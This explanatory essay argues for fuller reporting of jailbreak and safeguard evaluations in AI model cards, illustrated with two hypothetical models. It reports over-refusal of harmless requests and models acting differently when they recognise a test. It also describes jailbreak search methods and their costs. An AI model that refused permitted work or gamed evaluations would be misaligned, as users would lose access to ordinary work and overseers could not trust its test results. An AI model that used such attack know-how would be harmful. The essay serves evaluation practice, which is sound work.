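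The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, so it shows how much the safeguards hinder ordinary users. In the specimen, Alder refuses three times as many harmless requests as Birch, which a company serving chemists might not accept. The rate depends on which harmless requests the testers choose, and companies sometimes publish a similar figure that measures something else. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when Fable 5 launched, said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes sessions in which the safeguards were right to trigger, and one session can contain many requests, so the share of harmless requests refused could be much lower.

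Performance on ordinary work is another measure of the safeguards' drawbacks. Paddo points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. In a footnote, Anthropic attributes the gap to cyber safeguards, although the tasks are unrelated to cybersecurity.

The last row gives the judge's miss rate, which is similar for both models, so missed successes can't explain the gap between 24% and 62%. The table would also need a row for false alarms if people hadn't read every flagged reply. At a true rate of 2%, a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of refusals would raise the reported rate to about 3%.

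No row shows whether the models behaved differently because they recognised a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 card on this point. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, a judge found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. But Anthropic published little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. The audit measures misaligned behaviour, not resistance to jailbreaks, but if a model refuses more often when it suspects a test, its pass rate will overstate how often it refuses real users.

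A developer with room for only a few of these rows should keep ASR@1, ASR@100, the weakest serious category under the best attack, search effort and over-refusal. The two models tie on ASR@1 and differ on the other four.

### Four proposals

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for anyone who wants to compare attack success rates:

- Define what the rate measures, for example with an explicit threat model.
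- Compare only quantities that would support the conclusion if measured perfectly.
- Check that answering the test requests really would be harmful.
- Report the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack, and correct for them where they differ much.

The specimen entry falls short of the last one, because it doesn't split the judge's errors by attack.

They also warn that researchers often can't repair a badly defined rate afterwards unless the testers logged their results in detail. Developers could address this by publishing the verdict on every attempt, along with the request's number, its harm category and the attack family. For Alder's plain requests, that would be a 50,000-line file with no harmful text. Anyone could then calculate ASR at any k up to 100, weight the attack families differently or compare two models request by request.

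Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming done only to find examples. One working universal jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, even without a success rate.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), from the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations. Several would fill in rows of the specimen entry: results by type of biological risk on benchmarks shared by all companies, false positives on harmless prompts, how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs once they have. GovAI also wants a separate assessment for each major way a company offers a model, which would clear up the confusion over Fable and Mythos. The rest cover how safeguards should strengthen as models become more capable, how developers should reassess safeguards when new findings emerge, and how vetted scientists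 can get fuller access.

The report acknowledges that current tests focus on safeguards in the model and largely ignore access controls and monitoring after release. Both can matter a good deal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists monitoring alongside blocking among the company's defences.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is a pass-or-fail test. Timm and colleagues require that no known or easily found combination of their 67 techniques can reliably get a model to help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty. They say a model that passes may still be insecure, but one that fails lacks defences other companies already use.

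The numbers strongly support that asymmetry. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. If FAR.AI draws 1,000 of them uniformly at random and none works, up to 0.3% could still work, which would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. Version 1.0 of the standard also leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, so a pass is weak evidence that the model would resist a skilled attacker. A model card that reports a pass should include the version of the standard and the number of combinations tried.

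In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a way to grade individual jailbreaks. The method resembles CVSS, the system security teams use to score software flaws, and grades a jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A few months earlier, Anthropic had published an early draft of its own severity framework, written with partners that use its models to secure software.

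A shared scale would help with disputes that success rates can't settle. SecurityWeek reported that a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already public. According to AI Frontiers, even well-connected testers find that companies contest how severe a jailbreak is and decide for themselves when to fix it.

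But a severity grade applies to a single jailbreak, and a model can have many. A card that reported "one severe jailbreak found" would also need to include how long people searched. If the scale combines its three parts into one score, an extremely dangerous jailbreak that is hard to use could also tie with a mildly harmful one that is easy to use.

GovAI wants companies to use the same benchmarks so that buyers can compare companies, but Chouldechova and colleagues want each tester to start from the threat that matters in the case at hand, which may differ from one company to the next. A model card can do both by reporting a small set of shared benchmarks for comparison and including a longer section on the developer's own threat models.

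### What could go wrong with publishing more

The most serious objection is that detail helps attackers. A criminal could learn from Birch's entry which kind of attack to use and on which topic. This matters little when the weakness is cheap to find. FAR.AI's random search, for example, found universal jailbreaks for an average of $58 each on Grok and $278 each on Gemini. It matters more for a well-protected model, where knowing the right family of attacks could save an attacker weeks of work.

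Developers can publish rates without publishing prompts, and can wait to describe a weakness until they have fixed it. FAR.AI printed shortened transcripts and sent the full ones privately to the companies involved. The most sensitive results can go into a confidential annex for regulators and outside testers. Anthropic already does something similar with its *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form with a section explaining the scope of the redactions. An annex only helps the public if someone independent reads it and can say whether the published summary is fair.

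It matters that those readers are independent. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Outsiders therefore have no obvious way to get a result into most companies' model cards.

Developers can also start aiming for a published figure. Ulurmak and Kurban discuss this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. A developer judged on ASR@100 for plain requests could train hard on those and leave the model just as vulnerable to rewritten ones. Keeping test items secret helps, and Gray Swan does so for this reason. Publishing several statistics also helps, because readers of the card can then see if one improved at the expense of another. Neither fully solves the problem, because a company that runs its own tests can still choose which attacks to include.

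Testing for Alder's entry would cost about $25,000, plus the cost of having people label replies. The entry needs about 60,000 replies to plain, templated and rewritten requests, which would cost $1,200 at a hypothetical 2 cents each. The 120 hours of expert searching would cost $24,000 at $200 an hour. These are small sums for a company that trains frontier models, but not for a university group that fine-tunes an open model. It would be reasonable to ask less of developers whose models can't give much dangerous help.

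Results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had added a new classifier by early July, according to Poireault. It loosened the biology filters in August, released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Readers can learn almost nothing about the November product from a universal jailbreak search run in June.

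Mitchell and colleagues had already argued for a new card with each release. They compared two versions of a classifier that scores how toxic a comment is. The first did badly on several words for identity groups, such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one performed much more evenly across them. For today's models, a card should give the date and version beside each figure, and developers should rerun the automated tests whenever they change a filter. They can't repeat 120 hours of expert work every time, so the card should also show which figures predate the latest change.

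Finally, many buyers want one number. Artificial Analysis built its Safety Index partly to help decision-makers choose between models, and few of them will read 319 pages. GovAI suggests combining results into "safeguard levels", which could be a good compromise if a model had to pass every test to reach a level. Birch could make up for its weakness on chemical weapons by refusing fewer harmless requests under a weighted average, but not under a level that also required an ASR below 50% in every serious category. The level would still hide differences between models that pass, so it should accompany the detailed entry rather than replace it.

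### What the law requires

The rules in force require much less than the specimen entry includes. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can comply. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. As passed, neither law prescribes a number of attempts, a confidence interval or a breakdown by attack.

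The nonprofit evaluator METR (2025) wrote an example company framework based mainly on the EU code and partly on the California act. An earlier METR version provides for independent outside assessments, deadlines for reporting serious incidents and a review of the framework at least once a year. A developer could follow all of these process rules without publishing anything that would distinguish Alder from Birch.

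Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's biology tests. He agrees with the company that the model stayed below its higher risk threshold, but asks what result would have crossed it.

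Thresholds matter for jailbreaks too. If a model card says only that attackers broke through 57.1% of the time after 200 attempts with safeguards on, readers can't tell whether the developer considers that acceptable. A developer that sets no threshold before testing can decide afterwards that any result is acceptable.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would give federal agencies six months to set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would check compliance from inside the companies, much as examiners do at large banks. The agencies would still have to decide how to measure whether a safeguard is strong enough, and a limit on ASR@1 alone would treat Alder and Birch the same.
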